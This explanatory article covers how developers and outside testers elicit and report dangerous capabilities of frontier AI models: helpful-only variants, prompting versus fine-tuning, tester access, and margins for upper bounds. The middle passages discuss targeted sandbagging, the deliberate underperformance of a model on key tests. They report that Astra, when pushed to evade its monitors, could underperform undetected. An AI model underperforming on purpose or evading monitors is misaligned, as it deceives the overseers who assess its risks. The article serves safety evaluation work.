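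OpenAI concluded that Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. A conclusion like this doesn't need an upper bound on the model's capability, because once prompts and tools have shown that a model can do something dangerous, further elicitation can't reverse the finding. The developer then has to turn to safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar approach to chemical and biological risks. Experts and non-experts worked with a helpful-only version that had extended reasoning, web search and research tools. Anthropic used the same version for several automated tests, but ran its automated tests of novel biological threats on the final model. The card's list of methods doesn't include fine-tuning on the tasks. The helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

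Even small changes to a test can reverse the order of models with similar scores. When Anthropic updated a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful.

Anthropic also uses helpful-only models outside biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in a simulated covert influence campaign, a version of the model with reduced safety training was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

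Evaluators who rely on a prompted helpful-only model need to argue that the model isn't underperforming for some other reason. Redwood Research suggests listing the possible reasons and asking whether ordinary helpful-only training would have exposed each one. A general reluctance to do harmful tasks would probably show up throughout that training, so a few dangerous examples should be enough to remove it. But a model that deliberately underperformed only on the most important tests could keep doing so after the training.

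Redwood Research thought the models of its time were probably incapable of such targeted underperformance. This is harder to assume now, because when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught. That weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone, though it doesn't show that Astra underperformed this way in its real capability tests.

Testers sometimes know that they haven't got the best out of a model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic reported eliciting the model too poorly on one test of sabotage strategy to be confident in the result. In such cases, a developer can act as if the model has the ability. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able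 to help people with basic training make known weapons, though it says it can't be fully confident either way. This approach avoids relying on an uncertain upper bound on a model's ability, but it restricts some models unnecessarily.

### Why testers still rely on prompts

Outside testers often have to rely on prompting because they can't fine-tune the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these testers often get only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but can't inspect or change the weights. They also tend to get days rather than weeks for testing. Two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to collect training data, run several fine-tuning jobs and investigate failures.

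*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and having copies of a model criticise each other, none of which changes the model's weights. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Its checklist asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test answers from leaking and record negative results. It also recommends considering how much skill, specialist knowledge and computing power each kind of attacker would have.

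METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that testers correcting for poor elicitation can overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some of its failures as spurious. Fixing a tool that crashed is reasonable, but if an agent fails because it keeps choosing the wrong tool, ignoring the failure could credit the model with an ability it lacks.

Developers have the weights, but task-specific fine-tuning still requires new data and at least one new training run for each task, whereas they can reuse one helpful-only model across many tests. Reinforcement learning also took far more processor time than prompt search in Ziems and colleagues' comparison.

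Expert data may be an even tighter limit. OpenAI's test on unpublished lab procedures has 156 questions, based on 52 procedures that scientists wrote for it. Using half the questions for training would leave 78 for measurement. With accuracy near 50%, this would raise the standard error from 4.0 to 5.7 percentage points if the questions were independent. Questions about the same procedure aren't, so the true standard error is probably larger.

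Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could let outside testers fine-tune a model through a restricted interface without giving them the weights. The testers could still produce a more dangerous model or leak what they learned about the original model's weaknesses, and supporting them would take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend the deepest access, which includes fine-tuning, mainly for models that are much more capable than earlier ones or when a deployment decision depends on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

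### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that were still on. To let readers check an upper bound, a developer should report the results of both searches and what went into them. For a made-up hacking test with a danger threshold of 50%, the entry might look like this.

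| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Best prompt score | 31%, with the original weights |
| Prompt search | 200 prompts, 20,000 rollouts, 10 processor-hours |
| Best fine-tuned score | 36%, starting from the best prompt |
| Training | 1,500 short and 60 long exercises, three runs, 300 processor-hours |
| Final measurement | 500 new tasks, one attempt each |
| Control tasks, before and after training | Tool use 88% and 87%; following instructions 91% and 90% |
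| Safety margin | 8 points for ability that elicitation may have missed |

The fine-tuned score comes from only 500 tasks, so the true average could be higher. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is at most 41.5% with 95% confidence, which is 5.5 points above the score. Adding the 8-point safety margin gives 49.5%, just below the danger threshold. If the threshold were 45%, the same results wouldn't support a claim that the model is below it.

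The developer also needs to justify the 8-point margin. They could hide a known ability in several copies of the model, apply the same elicitation procedure to each, and use the largest shortfall as the margin. Deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than ordinary ones, so a cautious developer would increase the margin further. If the fine-tuned model scored below the best prompt, or its score on the control tasks fell sharply, that would suggest that training had gone wrong and the margin was too small.

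The developer should also state which users the bound covers and when the tests took place. The bound in the example does not cover an attacker who can make 300 attempts at each task, or one who has the weights and a hundred times the training budget.
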